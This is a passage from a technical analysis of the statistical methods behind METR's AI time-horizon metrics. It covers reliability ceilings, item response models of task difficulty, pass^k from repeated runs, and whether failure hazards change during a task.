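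These methods keep failures on easy tasks from changing the estimate at several hours. The price is that successes at other lengths say little about the top of the curve, which then depends on the few failures that happen to occur there. Suppose an AI attempts 50 tasks in each of four length bands, with these results:

| Human time | Failures out of 50 | Isotonic estimate of success |
|---|---|---|
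| 1 to 4 minutes | 0 | 100% |
| 4 to 16 minutes | 1 | 99% |
| 16 to 64 minutes | 0 | 99% |
| 64 to 256 minutes | 5 | 90% |

Isotonic regression averages the second and third bands because success rises from 98% to 100% between them. Fitted success therefore stays at 99% or more up to 64 minutes. One more failure in the third band would lower the average to 98% and reduce T99 from 64 minutes to four. A single run changes T99 sixteenfold even with these 200 tasks, which are nearly as many as in METR's entire suite.

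Local regression has a similar weakness. Barry used half of the data to estimate each point, or about 114 tasks if every task counts once, so a 1% failure rate would mean about one failed task. Wider windows would make the estimate steadier, but they would mix short tasks with longer ones on which the AI fails more often. A flexible curve may also never cross the target success rate. When Barry added noise to the human times for SIMEX, some of the local fits never fell to 50%, so he couldn't calculate an adjusted T50 for local regression.

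Barry fitted a separate spline to each AI, and these splines predicted unseen results less well than a log-logistic curve with a shared slope. Fithian thinks the separate fitting is the likely reason, and got better predictions from a single spline shared by all the AIs. Sharing the spline provides much more data on the common shape, but it doesn't add any short tasks to the suite.

### Why better average predictions say little about T99

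Across the methods Barry considers reasonable, Opus 4.6's T50 varies by a factor of about 1.5 and its T80 by a factor of two. Other AIs' horizons vary less. Since METR's interval for Opus 4.6's T50 runs from about 5 to 66 hours, the choice of curve matters less than which tasks are in the suite. Barry draws the same conclusion about the published horizons, but it doesn't hold for T99, where the fits in the table differ by a factor of 11.

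To compare the methods, Barry used *cross-validation*, which tests a curve on results it wasn't fitted to. He left out an AI's runs on one task family, fitted the curve to the rest, and predicted the missing results. He repeated this for every family and AI. Leaving out whole families avoids testing the curve on tasks nearly identical to those it was fitted to.

The shared slope predicted best by both squared error and log-likelihood. Barry takes this as a sign that estimating a separate slope for each AI adds more noise than information. Local regression, the Weibull curve and most of the logistic fits performed about equally well. These included METR's earlier fit with the mistaken penalty, which predicted unseen results about as well as the corrected fit. That mistake had changed some T50 values by up to 20% but barely affected the test results, so the test is unlikely to reveal an error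 confined to success rates above 99%.

The arithmetic of squared error explains why. Suppose a curve predicts a 0.5% failure rate on short tasks where the true rate is 2%. The predicted success rate is then above 99% when the true one is 98%, but this mistake adds only 0.000225 per run to the expected squared error. On tasks with a 50% success rate, even a perfect prediction has an expected squared error of 0.25 per run, over a thousand times as much.

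Fithian's analysis uses a related identity, in which the Brier score (the average squared error of predicted probabilities) combines scores for the horizons at every success rate from 0% to 100%, weighted equally. Horizons at 99% and above therefore get only 1% of the weight. Log-likelihood is more sensitive to errors near 100%, but that sensitivity means a few broken tasks can determine which curve scores best.

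The cross-validation is therefore a good reason to prefer a shared slope for estimating T50, and probably T80, but it is very weak evidence for the same fit's two-minute T99 estimate for Opus 4.6.

### Lapses in psychology and exams

Psychologists who study perception worked on the same problem decades earlier. In a typical experiment, an observer tries to detect a faint image at several levels of contrast. The *psychometric function* relates the proportion of correct answers to the strength of the stimulus, much as a success curve relates success to human time. Observers sometimes blink or press the wrong button, so they miss even a stimulus that is easy to see. Psychologists call these errors *lapses*. The usual formula is

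ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)F(x)

where F is an S-shaped curve, γ is the success rate from guessing, and λ is the lapse rate. An AI can rarely guess its way through a software task. With γ at zero, the formula becomes (1 − λ)F(x), and Barry's ceiling corresponds to a lapse rate of 0.5%.

*The psychometric function I* (Wichmann and Hill, 2000) shows how much one lapse can distort the estimated slope. In its example, an observer completes six blocks of 50 trials, and in the block with the strongest stimulus gets every trial right except the last. If the fit assumes no lapses, that one miss cuts the estimated slope almost in half, from 1.045 to 0.560. Letting the fit estimate the lapse rate as well gives a slope of 1.062 and a lapse rate of 1.4%.

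They then simulated experiments with 120 to 960 trials and true lapse rates from 0% to 5%. Ignoring lapses made the estimated slopes up to 30% too shallow. The bias was worst when the experiment included stimuli that the observer should detect almost every time. Adding trials did not reduce the bias but narrowed the intervals around the wrong value, so the true value often fell outside the 95% interval. METR could face the same problem if it enlarged its suite but kept a curve with no ceiling below 100%.

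Wichmann and Hill recommend estimating the lapse rate along with the slope, within a narrow range such as 0% to 6%. In their simulations, a fixed lapse rate worked only when it was within about one percentage point of the true rate. Lapse rates in their own experiments varied more than that, with estimates for a single observer ranging from 0% to 5%. A ceiling of 99.5% may well be close enough for T50 or T80, but for T99 an error of one percentage point is as large as the entire 1% failure rate.

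The psychologist Nicolaas Prins disputes how well the remedy works. In 2012 he tried to replicate the result and still found systematic biases in thresholds and slopes when the lapse rate was free to vary. Wichmann and Hill themselves warn that their estimates of the lapse rate are poor, because lapses are rare and only those at high stimulus levels affect the fit. They accept this because they include the lapse rate only to reduce bias in the threshold and slope, but an evaluator who wants T99 needs a good estimate of the lapse rate itself.

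Exam researchers had added a similar ceiling to item response theory. The standard three-parameter model describes each question by its difficulty, how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones, and the chance of guessing the answer. Barton and Lord (1981), in *An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model*, added a fourth parameter, an upper limit on the success rate of even the best students. *Item Discrimination, Guessing and Carelessness Asymptotes* describes this limit as a measure of carelessness. The limit can differ between questions, while Barry's ceiling is the same for all tasks.

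The extra parameter improved the likelihood in only two of Barton and Lord's four data sets, and it generally left the estimates of students' ability unchanged. That result is reassuring for measures of overall ability such as T50, but it provides little evidence about T99, which depends directly on the limit. The manual for Winsteps, a program for analysing exams, warns that estimates of such limits may be poor when there is little data near them. Many analysts therefore assume a value for the limit, as Barry did.

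### Whether a T99 exists at all

With a ceiling c, the log-logistic curve gives

T_q = h((c − q)/q)^(1/β)

When c is 1, this is METR's usual formula. As c approaches q, the horizon shrinks to zero, and when c is at or below q there is no horizon. The table varies only c. It keeps h at 684 minutes and β at 0.645, which match Barry's fit for Opus 4.6 with the 99.5% ceiling.

| Ceiling | T80 | T99 |
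|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 minutes | 33 seconds |
| 99.9% | 79 minutes | 28 seconds |
| 99.5% | 77 minutes | 11 seconds |
| 99.2% | 75 minutes | 2.7 seconds |
| 99.1% | 74 minutes | 0.9 seconds |
| 99% | 74 minutes | none |

T80 hardly changes with the ceiling, so we can't tell which ceiling is right from tasks near T80. If we assume a ceiling of 0.995, every AI has a T99 and none has a 99.5% horizon, regardless of the data. If Barry had instead assumed a failure rate of 1 in 100, the other end of the range he cites for humans, no AI would have a T99.

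An evaluator could instead try to estimate the ceiling, but showing that it is above 99% takes at least 299 tasks, as many as testing a 99% claim directly.

METR's 66 SWAA tasks fall far short of that. Suppose every lapse rate from 0% to 6% is equally likely beforehand, as in Wichmann and Hill's fits, and that lapses are the only cause of failure on tasks this short. If an AI then succeeds on one run of every SWAA task, the probability that its ceiling is above 99% is only about 50%. With one failure, it is 16%.

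The tasks would also have to be short enough for length to cause almost no failures. Under the fit with the 99.5% ceiling, length causes failures in about 0.5% of runs on ten-second tasks, as many as the ceiling does. On one-second tasks it causes failures in about 0.1% of runs, so an evaluator would need tasks about that short to see the ceiling clearly. Very little of the work people want to give AIs takes so little time.

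Even an exact estimate of the ceiling wouldn't show what causes it, because runs wrongly marked as failures lower observed success in the same way as a true limit on the AI's reliability. For Opus 4.6, a measured ceiling of 99.5% would mean a T99 of 11 seconds if the failures are the AI's own mistakes, but 33 seconds if they are benchmark errors. With a measured ceiling of 99%, the AI would have a T99 only if benchmark errors caused the failures. Telling these cases apart requires checking the individual failures.

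## Unequal difficulty among tasks of the same length

An AI that succeeds in 99% of runs on a set of 100 ten-minute tasks may fail 1% of the time on each task, as a reliability ceiling implies, or it may always fail on one task and never on the others. METR's success curve can't distinguish these cases, because it measures difficulty only by how long a task takes humans. Item response theory (IRT) models can, because they estimate each task's difficulty from the results of many AIs.

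In the IRT models discussed here, the difficulty of a task depends on its human time and on a random deviation:

d = f(ln t) + u

The function f gives the average difficulty of tasks with human time t, and u is how much harder or easier one task is than that average. The standard deviation of u, the *difficulty spread* (s), measures how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. In the simplest version, f(ln t) is ln t, so u can be read as a change in length. A ten-minute task with u = ln 5 is as hard for AIs as an average 50-minute task.

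### Typical and marginal horizons

When tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, T80 and T99 can be defined in two ways. The *typical horizon* is the length at which an AI reaches the stated success rate on a task of average difficulty for its length. The *marginal horizon* is the length at which it reaches that rate on a task drawn at random from all tasks of that length. Averaging the success rate over tasks, as in METR's curve, gives the marginal horizon.

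With a probit curve, the gap between the two horizons has an exact formula. Let h be T50 and b the slope, so that the success rate on a task with human time t and deviation u is

p(t, u) = Φ(b(ln h − ln t − u))

For the typical horizon, u is 0. If z_q is the value at which Φ equals q (0 at 50%, 0.84 at 80% and 2.33 at 99%), solving for t gives

typical T_q = h exp(−z_q/b)

For the marginal horizon, think of each run as a random draw ε from a standard normal distribution, with the run succeeding if b(ln h − ln t) − bu + ε is above zero. For a randomly chosen task, u is random too. The sum −bu + ε is normal with variance 1 + b²s², so dividing by its standard deviation gives the average success rate:

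p(t) = Φ(b(ln h − ln t)/√(1 + b²s²))

This is the standard way to average a probit curve over a normal random effect, and *Non-linear mixed models in the analysis of mediated longitudinal data* uses the same rescaling. The average is another probit curve with the same T50 and a flatter slope, and it gives

marginal T_q = h exp(−z_q√(1 + b²s²)/b)

typical T_q / marginal T_q = exp(z_q(√(1 + b²s²) − 1)/b)

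The table shows both horizons for an AI with a T50 of four hours, a slope of 1 and a difficulty spread of 1.5.

| Success rate | Typical horizon | Marginal horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours | 4 hours | 1 |
| 80% | 103 minutes | 53 minutes | 2.0 |
| 90% | 67 minutes | 24 minutes | 2.8 |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 6.5 |
| 99.9% | 11 minutes | 55 seconds | 12 |

The horizons agree at 50% because the effects of harder and easier tasks cancel out there. Near 100%, easier tasks can't make up for harder ones. At the typical T99 of 23 minutes, the AI succeeds in 99% of runs on a task of average difficulty. Its success rate falls to 80% on a task one standard deviation harder and to 25% on a task two standard deviations harder, while an easier task can raise it by at most one percentage point. The average success rate over all 23-minute tasks is therefore only 90%.

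The formula also shows how much of a flat success curve comes from unequal tasks. If b_m is the slope of the average curve, then

1/b_m² = 1/b² + s²

The first term on the right reflects chance differences between runs of the same task, and the second reflects differences between tasks. Even if an AI always got the same result on the same task, b_m could not exceed 1/s. With a spread of 1.5, the marginal T99 would then still be only 1/33 of T50.

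The marginal horizon is the relevant one for someone who delegates a task without knowing whether it is unusually hard for the AI. Someone who can recognise the hard tasks in advance can do those themselves and get a higher success rate from the AI on the rest.

### Moss's estimates

Jonas Moss applied an IRT model to METR's Time Horizon 1.1 data in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026). It is based on the two-parameter logistic model, which exam researchers have used since the 1960s:

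logit(p) = a(α − d)

Here α is the AI's ability, d the task's difficulty, and a the task's *discrimination*, or how sharply it separates strong AIs from weak ones. The slope in this model varies by task, not by AI as in METR's. Moss made average difficulty a linear function of ln t and let each task deviate from it at random. Ability depends on release date, with a random deviation for each AI.

Moss fitted the model by Bayesian methods, drawing many sets of parameter values in proportion to their probability given the data and the priors. Calculating a horizon from each set gives an interval for any success rate without refitting the model. The intervals include uncertainty about task difficulty, but Moss did not test how much they depend on the priors.

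The estimated standard deviation of difficulty among tasks of the same length is equivalent to multiplying a task's length by 4.7 (s is about 1.55), so a task two standard deviations harder than average is as hard as an average task roughly 23 times as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss obtained a typical T80 of 21 minutes and a marginal T80 of 0.8 minutes, while METR had published 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR's T80 values are too long by roughly a factor of ten.

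The gap has less effect on forecasts. If ability keeps growing steadily, Moss's typical T80 reaches one month in February 2029, and the marginal T80 does so 20 months later, in October 2030. At Moss's estimated doubling time of 4.3 months, that delay is about 4.7 doublings, which matches the 26-fold gap.

However, the difficulty spread alone can't account for a factor of 26. As b grows, the exponent in the ratio formula approaches z_q × s, so with a spread of 1.55 the ratio at 80% can't exceed 3.7. Moss's logistic curves have the same limit. Variation in discrimination may explain the rest. On a task with low discrimination, the AI's success rate rises slowly as its ability moves above the task's difficulty, so a few such tasks can lower the average success rate. Suppose a tenth of tasks have a log-logistic slope of 0.3 and the rest have a slope of 1, all with the same T50. T80 is then 13%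 shorter than if every task had a slope of 1, but T99 is about one-eighteenth as long.

### The exchange with Kwa and Barry

Moss had written that METR computes roughly the typical horizon. Kwa replied in the comments on Moss's post that METR's method is closer to computing the marginal horizon, because the fit near one hour includes every run of every task listed at about that length. METR never estimates an average difficulty for each length, so it cannot calculate a typical horizon. Kwa also asked why Moss's marginal estimates were so low. For the model Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, Moss estimated a typical T80 of about 110 minutes and a marginal T80 of five minutes, while METR's estimate was 42 minutes.

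Barry made the related argument that a statistical model that includes task deviations has to average over them to get a marginal horizon, while a model without them captures their effect through a flatter curve. Moss withdrew the claim that METR's method gives the typical horizon, but doubted that a fit could capture the marginal horizon without explicitly averaging over task difficulty.

Kwa and Barry have the better argument on this point. In the probit case, the average curve is also a probit curve, so a fit that ignores task deviations can recover it exactly. *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model* explains that the usual maximum-likelihood fit can estimate a marginal logistic model while ignoring which results belong to the same group. But the average of log-logistic curves isn't log-logistic, and this matters more at 99% than at 80%. Suppose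 every task has a log-logistic slope of 1.7, about as steep as the probit curve in the table, and the difficulty spread is 1.5. A log-logistic curve that matches the average success rates at T50 and T80 then puts T99 at about half its true value.

Barry had already built his own Bayesian model, which also calculates marginal horizons. For recent leading AIs, its T80 is about twice METR's. Its T50 values are often somewhat higher too, partly because of how he selected the data, and most of the differences are within the uncertainty. He suspects that expert-estimated times inflate Moss's difficulty spread. If an expert estimates one hour for a task that really takes four, it looks like an unusually hard one-hour task. Barry had heard that only about 60% of expert estimates are within a factor of three of the measured times. His model treats tasks with measured and estimated times separately,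 and defines the horizon only for the measured ones.

The timing errors that Barry published later allow a rough check of this explanation. If 29% of tasks have expert estimates and each of the others has two successful timed attempts, timing errors contribute a variance of about 0.54. Subtracting this from the variance of 2.40 in Moss's spread leaves 1.86, or a spread of 1.36. That lowers the largest possible ratio at 80% from 3.7 to 3.2, so timing errors probably account for only a small part of the 26-fold gap.

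A follow-up by Tomas Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, supports this. Korenblit added timing errors to the analysis and found that assuming larger errors for expert estimates did not change the results much. The repeated timings also contained more extreme values than a lognormal distribution would produce. Fits that assume lognormal errors may therefore treat some badly mistimed tasks as unusually hard, which would make the marginal T99 too short.

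All three agree that the marginal horizon is the right one to report. Kwa expects removing timing errors to raise METR's T80 towards the true marginal value. Removing the differences in difficulty as well would raise it further, to the typical value, but he would correct only the timing errors. Moss also expects the gap between typical and marginal horizons to shrink once a model allows for errors in human times. But Moss thinks the choice of priors would largely determine the result, and that it already largely determines T80.

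Moss and METR still disagree about the size of the marginal T80, and further argument about definitions won't settle it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fails more than a fifth of its runs on five-minute tasks if Moss's figure of 0.8 minutes is right, and less than a fifth if METR's figure of 15 minutes is right. Counting its failures on METR's tasks of about five minutes would help to decide between the two figures.

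The same analysis gives a rough estimate of the gap at 99%. In the earlier comparison of curves, the probit curve for Claude Opus 4.6 had a slope of 0.36 and a T99 of 69 seconds. If that is the average curve and s is 1.55, the slope for a single task is 0.44, and the T99 for a typical task is about 3.5 minutes. So even if researchers agreed on the data and the shape of the curve, they would still need to state whether a published T99 is for the average curve or for a typical task.

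In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Barry lists separate task difficulties and a fully Bayesian analysis among the remaining modelling options. By March 2026, he had not explored these models enough to present results, but he thinks they are relatively unlikely to move T50 or T80 outside METR's published intervals, which are wide. He doesn't discuss T99.

### A difficulty curve shared by all AIs

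Moss assumed that average difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, and saw little curvature in the data. *BRIDGE* also found a nearly straight line, with log human time and difficulty sharing 81% of their variance on METR's first suite. Drew Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the shape, using 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Their first model replaces the logarithm of human time with a monotone spline f:

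logit(p) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Each AI has its own ability α, while all AIs share β and f.

Their second model gives each task a difficulty of its own:

d = f(log₂ t) + family deviation + task deviation

The family deviation makes all tasks in a family harder or easier together. It replaces METR's practice of giving less weight to tasks in large families. The spreads of both deviations can change with human time, so unequal difficulty may matter more at some task lengths than at others. The model also allows for agreement between runs of the same task.

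Nguyen and Fithian define a marginal horizon, the task length at which an AI's average success rate equals q. At each length, they average over both deviations, as if the task were new and came from a new family. Their model treats the listed human times as exact, so the estimated spreads still include timing errors.

The fitted spline is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat and human time is a poor predictor of difficulty. T99 estimates for several leading AIs fall in or near this range, so reporting the failure rate at a few fixed lengths may be more informative there than a T99.

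The nearly straight lines that Moss and *BRIDGE* found don't rule out a flat stretch of this kind, because a line through tasks of all lengths can fit well and still miss a bend in one part. The correlation between length and difficulty may also be much weaker on other work. In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), Kwa cites OpenAI's finding that the price of a job in SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming tasks, didn't correlate with an AI's success rate. Kwa doesn't know why, since the price should be a decent proxy for hours of work.

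To test their models, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from a fit to the other four. They compared both models with the shared-slope fit that had done best in Barry's tests, using the Brier score, the log-likelihood, and two scores that directly measure performance on T50 and T80. They calculated each of the four scores with three ways of weighting tasks and families, which made 12 comparisons. Both models had better point estimates than the shared-slope fit on all 12.

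Much of the improvement came from AIs with a T50 of 2 to 15 minutes, which the flat stretch affects most. Some of their new T50 values are outside METR's published intervals. For most individual AIs, the intervals are too wide to show an improvement, and for the strongest AIs, all three fits give nearly the same success curve. The gains are therefore good evidence for the flat stretch but provide little evidence about how often the strongest AIs fail on short tasks.

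METR's published T50 values are effectively rescaled estimates of model ability, which differ slightly from horizons in human time. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the ability estimates from their second model, the results matched METR's T50 values almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own T50 values did. METR's straight-line assumption barely affects the ability estimates, because they depend on tasks of every length. But converting ability to a T99 requires knowing the exact shape of f near that length and how much difficulty varies among tasks there.

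### Scoring a horizon at a chosen success rate

The scores for T50 and T80 treat a horizon as a prediction. A horizon T_q predicts that the AI succeeds more than a fraction q of the time on shorter tasks and less than that on longer ones. Nguyen and Fithian's score adds a penalty for each run that goes against this prediction:

- A failure on a task shorter than T_q costs q.
- A success on a task longer than T_q costs 1 − q.

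At q = 0.8, the penalty is 0.8 for a failure below the horizon and 0.2 for a success above it, and lower scores are better. If an AI's true success rate on a task is p, the expected penalty is q(1 − p) when the task is placed below the horizon and (1 − q)p when it is placed above. The first is smaller exactly when p is greater than q, so an honest estimate, which puts the horizon where the success rate crosses q, has the lowest expected penalty.

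The score can also be calculated at q = 0.99, but the comparison would then depend on very few failures. Two proposed T99 values for the same AI receive the same penalties for every task shorter than both or longer than both, so only tasks with lengths between them affect the comparison. On those tasks, the longer value receives a penalty of 0.99 for each failure, and the shorter value receives a penalty of 0.01 for each success. The longer value therefore has the lower total penalty if the AI fails fewer than 1% of its runs on those tasks.

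In the earlier comparison of curves, Claude Opus 4.6 had a T99 of 19 seconds with a log-logistic curve and seven seconds with a Weibull curve. Suppose a suite has 20 tasks between those lengths, with six runs of each. The 19-second estimate gets the better score if at most one of the 120 runs fails, and otherwise the seven-second estimate does. If the true failure rate on these tasks is 2%, seven seconds is the better estimate, but 19 seconds gets the better score about 31% of the time even if all the runs are independent, and 67% of the time if all six runs of a task always have the same result. A single broken task that fails all six runs would be enough to give seven seconds the better score.

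Nguyen and Fithian found that the score was noisy at a single success rate, even in the middle of the curve, so they averaged it over a window of five percentage points on each side. Around 99%, that window would run from 94% to an impossible 104%. An evaluator could use a window from 98.5% to 99.5% instead, but this would remove less noise, and averaging would not add any failures to the data.

### What pooling across AIs can and cannot add

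An evaluator can use the results from all 26 AIs to judge whether a task is unusually hard. The difficulty estimates are also fairly robust to missing results. When *BRIDGE* randomly deleted half of its results and refitted the model, the new difficulties had a rank correlation above 0.97 with the old ones. If nearly every AI fails a short task, an IRT model can give the task a high difficulty instead of making each AI's curve flatter, but the evaluator still has to check whether the task is broken.

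Pooling can even give a failure rate for an AI that has never failed on a group of tasks. Suppose a weaker AI fails 20% of runs on a short task, so its odds of failure are 0.25, and a stronger AI's ability is three units higher on the logistic scale. If both AIs share the same slope, the stronger AI's odds of failure are lower by a factor of e³, or about 20, which gives a failure rate of 1.2%. Pooling thus uses the many failures of weak AIs to estimate a rate that would take hundreds of tasks to measure directly.

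But the calculation assumes that the stronger AI's failures become rarer as the logistic curve predicts. The weaker AI may fail because it can't do some step of the task, while the stronger one can do every step but occasionally misreads an instruction. In that case, the weaker AI's results contain little information about how often the stronger one misreads instructions, and the stronger AI's failure rate could be well above 1.2%. A shared slope doesn't solve this problem, because it is estimated mostly from failures on steps the AI can't do.

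Pooling adds the least information about tasks that every AI solves, because an evaluator can tell that they are easy but not how easy. Moss found a group of very short tasks whose estimated difficulty was far below what their length predicted, and thinks these tasks provide almost no information about difficulty. *BRIDGE* had the opposite problem with a cybersecurity benchmark and left out tasks that no AI had solved, because their difficulty estimates would have been unreliable. It also reduced METR's repeated runs of an AI on a task to a single result, which counted as a success if the AI succeeded at least half the time. An AI that succeeds in 60% of runs then looks the same as one that always succeeds, so *BRIDGE* can't use those runs to measure high reliability.

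Testing more AIs also can't show what the hardest tasks outside the suite are like. In the probit example with a slope of 1 and a difficulty spread of 1.5, the average failure at the marginal T99 occurs on a task 2.2 standard deviations harder than usual for its length. Only about one task in 44 is at least two standard deviations harder than usual, so a suite with 30 tasks of that length would contain 0.7 such tasks on average. Testing another hundred AIs on the same 30 tasks would give better estimates of those tasks' difficulty, but if none were that hard, the T99 estimate would depend entirely on the assumption that difficulty is normally distributed.

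## What repeated runs of the same task add

Running an AI repeatedly on the same tasks can distinguish two kinds of 99% success that look the same on METR's success curve. An *erratic* AI fails each task in one run out of a hundred, while a *consistent* AI always fails one task in a hundred and never fails the rest. Repeated runs do not show how the AI would do on other tasks.

The two AIs differ in *pass^k*, the probability that k separate runs of the same task all succeed:

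| Outcome | Erratic AI | Consistent AI |
|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds | 99% | 99% |
| Two runs both succeed (pass^2) | 98% | 99% |
| Ten runs all succeed (pass^10) | 90% | 99% |
| 100 runs all succeed (pass^100) | 37% | 99% |
| At least one of two runs succeeds | 99.99% | 99% |

Someone who can check the results and try again is better off with the erratic AI, since a second attempt cuts the failure rate from one in 100 to one in 10,000. The consistent AI fails the same tasks however often it tries, so a person has to do them. But it is more predictable. If it gets a company's daily sales report right once, it will keep getting it right, while the erratic AI will get the report wrong three or four times a year without warning. For someone who hands over a single new task and can't check the result, the two are equally risky.

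### How to estimate pass^k

Let p be an AI's success rate on one task. If the runs don't influence each other, the chance that k runs of that task all succeed is p^k, and pass^k is the average of p^k over all tasks.

Evaluators have to estimate p^k from a limited number of runs. With c successes in n runs, raising c/n to the power k gives a value that is too high on average. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives an estimator without this bias:

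estimated pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

This is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. For example, if an AI succeeds in five of six runs, 10 of the 15 possible pairs exclude the failed run, so the estimate of pass^2 is 67%, whereas squaring 5/6 would give 69%. The evaluator then averages the estimates over tasks. Since k can't exceed n, METR's six runs per task can give pass^6 but not pass^10. The formula also requires that earlier runs don't change anything that affects later ones, such as a database entry.

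The pass^k measure comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which AIs use software tools while dealing with a user. GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single runs, and its pass^8 was 25%. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) proves that differences between tasks can only raise pass^k above the k-th power of the single-run success rate. It recommends treating a large gap between the two as a warning that repeated runs are not independent samples.

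For two runs, the gap has a simple meaning. If S is the average success rate, pass^2 − S² is the variance of p between tasks. Dividing it by its largest possible value gives the correlation between two runs of the same task:

ρ = (pass^2 − S²)/(S(1 − S))

This is the ρ of the design effect, 0 for the erratic AI and 1 for the consistent one.

### How often METR's runs agree

Real AIs fall between these extremes. On METR's tasks near its T50, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, never on another third, and sometimes on the rest. If its success rate on the mixed third was 50%, its pass^2 would be 42%, compared with 25% if all the tasks had been equally hard for it and 50% if it had solved each task either every time or never. That would make ρ about 0.67. Only a third of its failures would be on the mixed tasks, so retrying could fix at most a third of them.

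Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the AI-task pairs in their data, all the runs had the same result. If runs were independent and the fitted success curve gave the right success rate for every task, only about 60% of pairs would have had matching runs. Human time therefore leaves out much of what makes a task easy or hard for a particular AI. This is why their item response model allows for correlated runs, which gives less weight to an AI's tenth run of a task than to its first.

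These figures don't show that AIs have near-perfect reliability on the tasks they solved in all six runs. An AI that succeeds in 90% of runs on a task has a 53% chance of succeeding in all six. By the zero-failure calculation, six successes show only that the success rate on that task is at least 61%, with 95% confidence. GPT-5 may fail one run in 20 or 50 on many of the tasks it seemed always to solve, which is too often for a 99% standard.

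In *The reliability gap*, an October 2026 preprint, Merlet Echavarría fitted curves to pass^4 to find the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time. Zhao reports that this length was on average 2.33 times shorter than T50 on METR's first suite and 2.39 times shorter on Time Horizon 1.1.

The reduction is small for a condition that requires all four runs to succeed. On a log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.81, like GPT-5's on the first suite, a task 2.33 times shorter than T50 has a single-run success rate of 66%. If every task of that length were equally hard, all four runs would succeed about 20% of the time, not 50%. The four-run horizon can't stand in for T99, because it is longer than even T80, which is four to six times shorter than T50.

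### Why the success curve cannot show how the hazard changes

Repeated runs are also relevant to the dispute about hazards. Ord concluded from the Weibull fits to METR's data that an AI's chance of failing in the next minute falls as it gets further into a task. Zhao, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, argues in his November 2026 preprint that no success curve of this kind can support that conclusion, however accurately METR measures it.

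He starts with the mixture described earlier, in which every task has a constant hazard but some tasks have higher hazards than others. At longer lengths, the AI fails almost all the high-hazard tasks, so most of its successes come from low-hazard tasks. The hazard calculated from the average curve therefore falls with length, even though the hazard within each task is constant.

A simple case shows how this produces METR's curve. Let the hazards λ follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. The average success rate at length t is then

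∫ h exp(−hλ) exp(−λt) dλ = h/(h + t) = 1/(1 + t/h)

where the integral runs over all hazards from zero upwards. The result is the log-logistic curve with a T50 of h and a slope of 1. Other distributions of hazards give the lower slopes, but none gives a slope above 1, because the hazard of such a curve rises at first, and an average of constant hazards can only produce one that falls or stays level. The slope is 1 or less whenever T80 is at most a quarter of T50. That was so for nine of the ten leading AIs in Zhao's Time Horizon 1.1 fits.

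Zhao also simulated an AI with a constant hazard in every task and fitted a Weibull curve to its results. The fitted shape parameter was 0.53, which would indicate a steeply falling hazard if read in the same way as the fits to METR's data.

The hazard could also change during a single task. It falls if the task's Weibull shape parameter w is below 1, stays constant if w is 1, and rises if w is above 1. Zhao proves that a log-logistic curve with slope β is compatible with every w from β upwards. Claude Opus 4.6 has a slope of about 0.61 in his fits, so its hazard within a task could be falling, constant or rising.

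### What the gap between one run and two reveals

Under Zhao's model, repeated runs can tell these possibilities apart. He gives each task its own difficulty factor Z, which survival analysts call a *frailty*, and writes the AI's success rate on it as

p = exp(−Z(t/s)^w)

where s sets the time scale. The chance that two runs both succeed is

p² = exp(−2Z(t/s)^w) = exp(−Z(2^(1/w) × t/s)^w)

This is the success rate of a single run on a task 2^(1/w) times as long with the same Z. The factor is the same for every Z, so it survives averaging over tasks:

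pass^2 at length t = single-run success rate at length 2^(1/w) × t

With a constant hazard, w is 1 and the factor is 2, because two runs of a one-hour task expose the AI to the same total hazard as one run of a two-hour task. If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour of a two-hour task has a higher hazard than the first, so the AI is more likely to succeed at two one-hour runs than at one two-hour run. The pass^2 curve is then less than one doubling to the left of the single-run curve. If the hazard falls, the distance is more than one doubling.

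The table shows three cases Zhao uses as an illustration, all with the same single-run curve and a slope of 0.8. The last two columns follow from his formulas.

| Hazard within a task | w | Distance between curves | pass^2 at T50 | Chance that a failed task fails again at T99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.8 | 1.25 doublings | 33% | 2% |
| Constant | 1 | 1 doubling | 36% | 27% |
| Rising | 2 | 0.5 doublings | 43% | 68% |

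The same success curve can result from almost any mixture of erratic and consistent failure at T99. The distance between the curves also determines the ratio for more than two runs. Merlet Echavarría's four-run horizons correspond to distances of 0.61 and 0.63 doublings under Zhao's conversion.

To estimate the distance, Zhao fits a log-logistic curve to single-run success rates, then shifts that curve horizontally, keeping its slope fixed, to fit the unbiased pass^2 estimates. If the distance is clearly below one doubling, the average hazard up to a given point in a task can't be constant or falling throughout. This holds even if the hazard within a task doesn't have the Weibull form, as long as the single-run curve is log-logistic.

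### Results on METR's data

Zhao applied the method to METR's two public data releases, which contain about 41,600 and 24,000 runs. The releases share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, so the second is not an independent check of the first. Neither release contains the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026.

None of the 95% intervals that Zhao counts as formal evidence was entirely above one doubling, so he found no sign that hazards fall during a task. For most leading AIs (those with a T50 of at least 100 minutes), the interval was entirely below one doubling. GPT-5's distance on the first suite was 0.27 doublings (95% interval 0.12 to 0.48). Requiring two successes instead of one would shorten its horizon by 17%, compared with 50% under a constant hazard.

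How well this result holds depends on which runs and tasks Zhao included. The table gives the number of leading AIs whose interval was entirely below one doubling:

| Runs and tasks included | First suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
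| Only tasks with estimated human times | no estimate | 0 of 6 |

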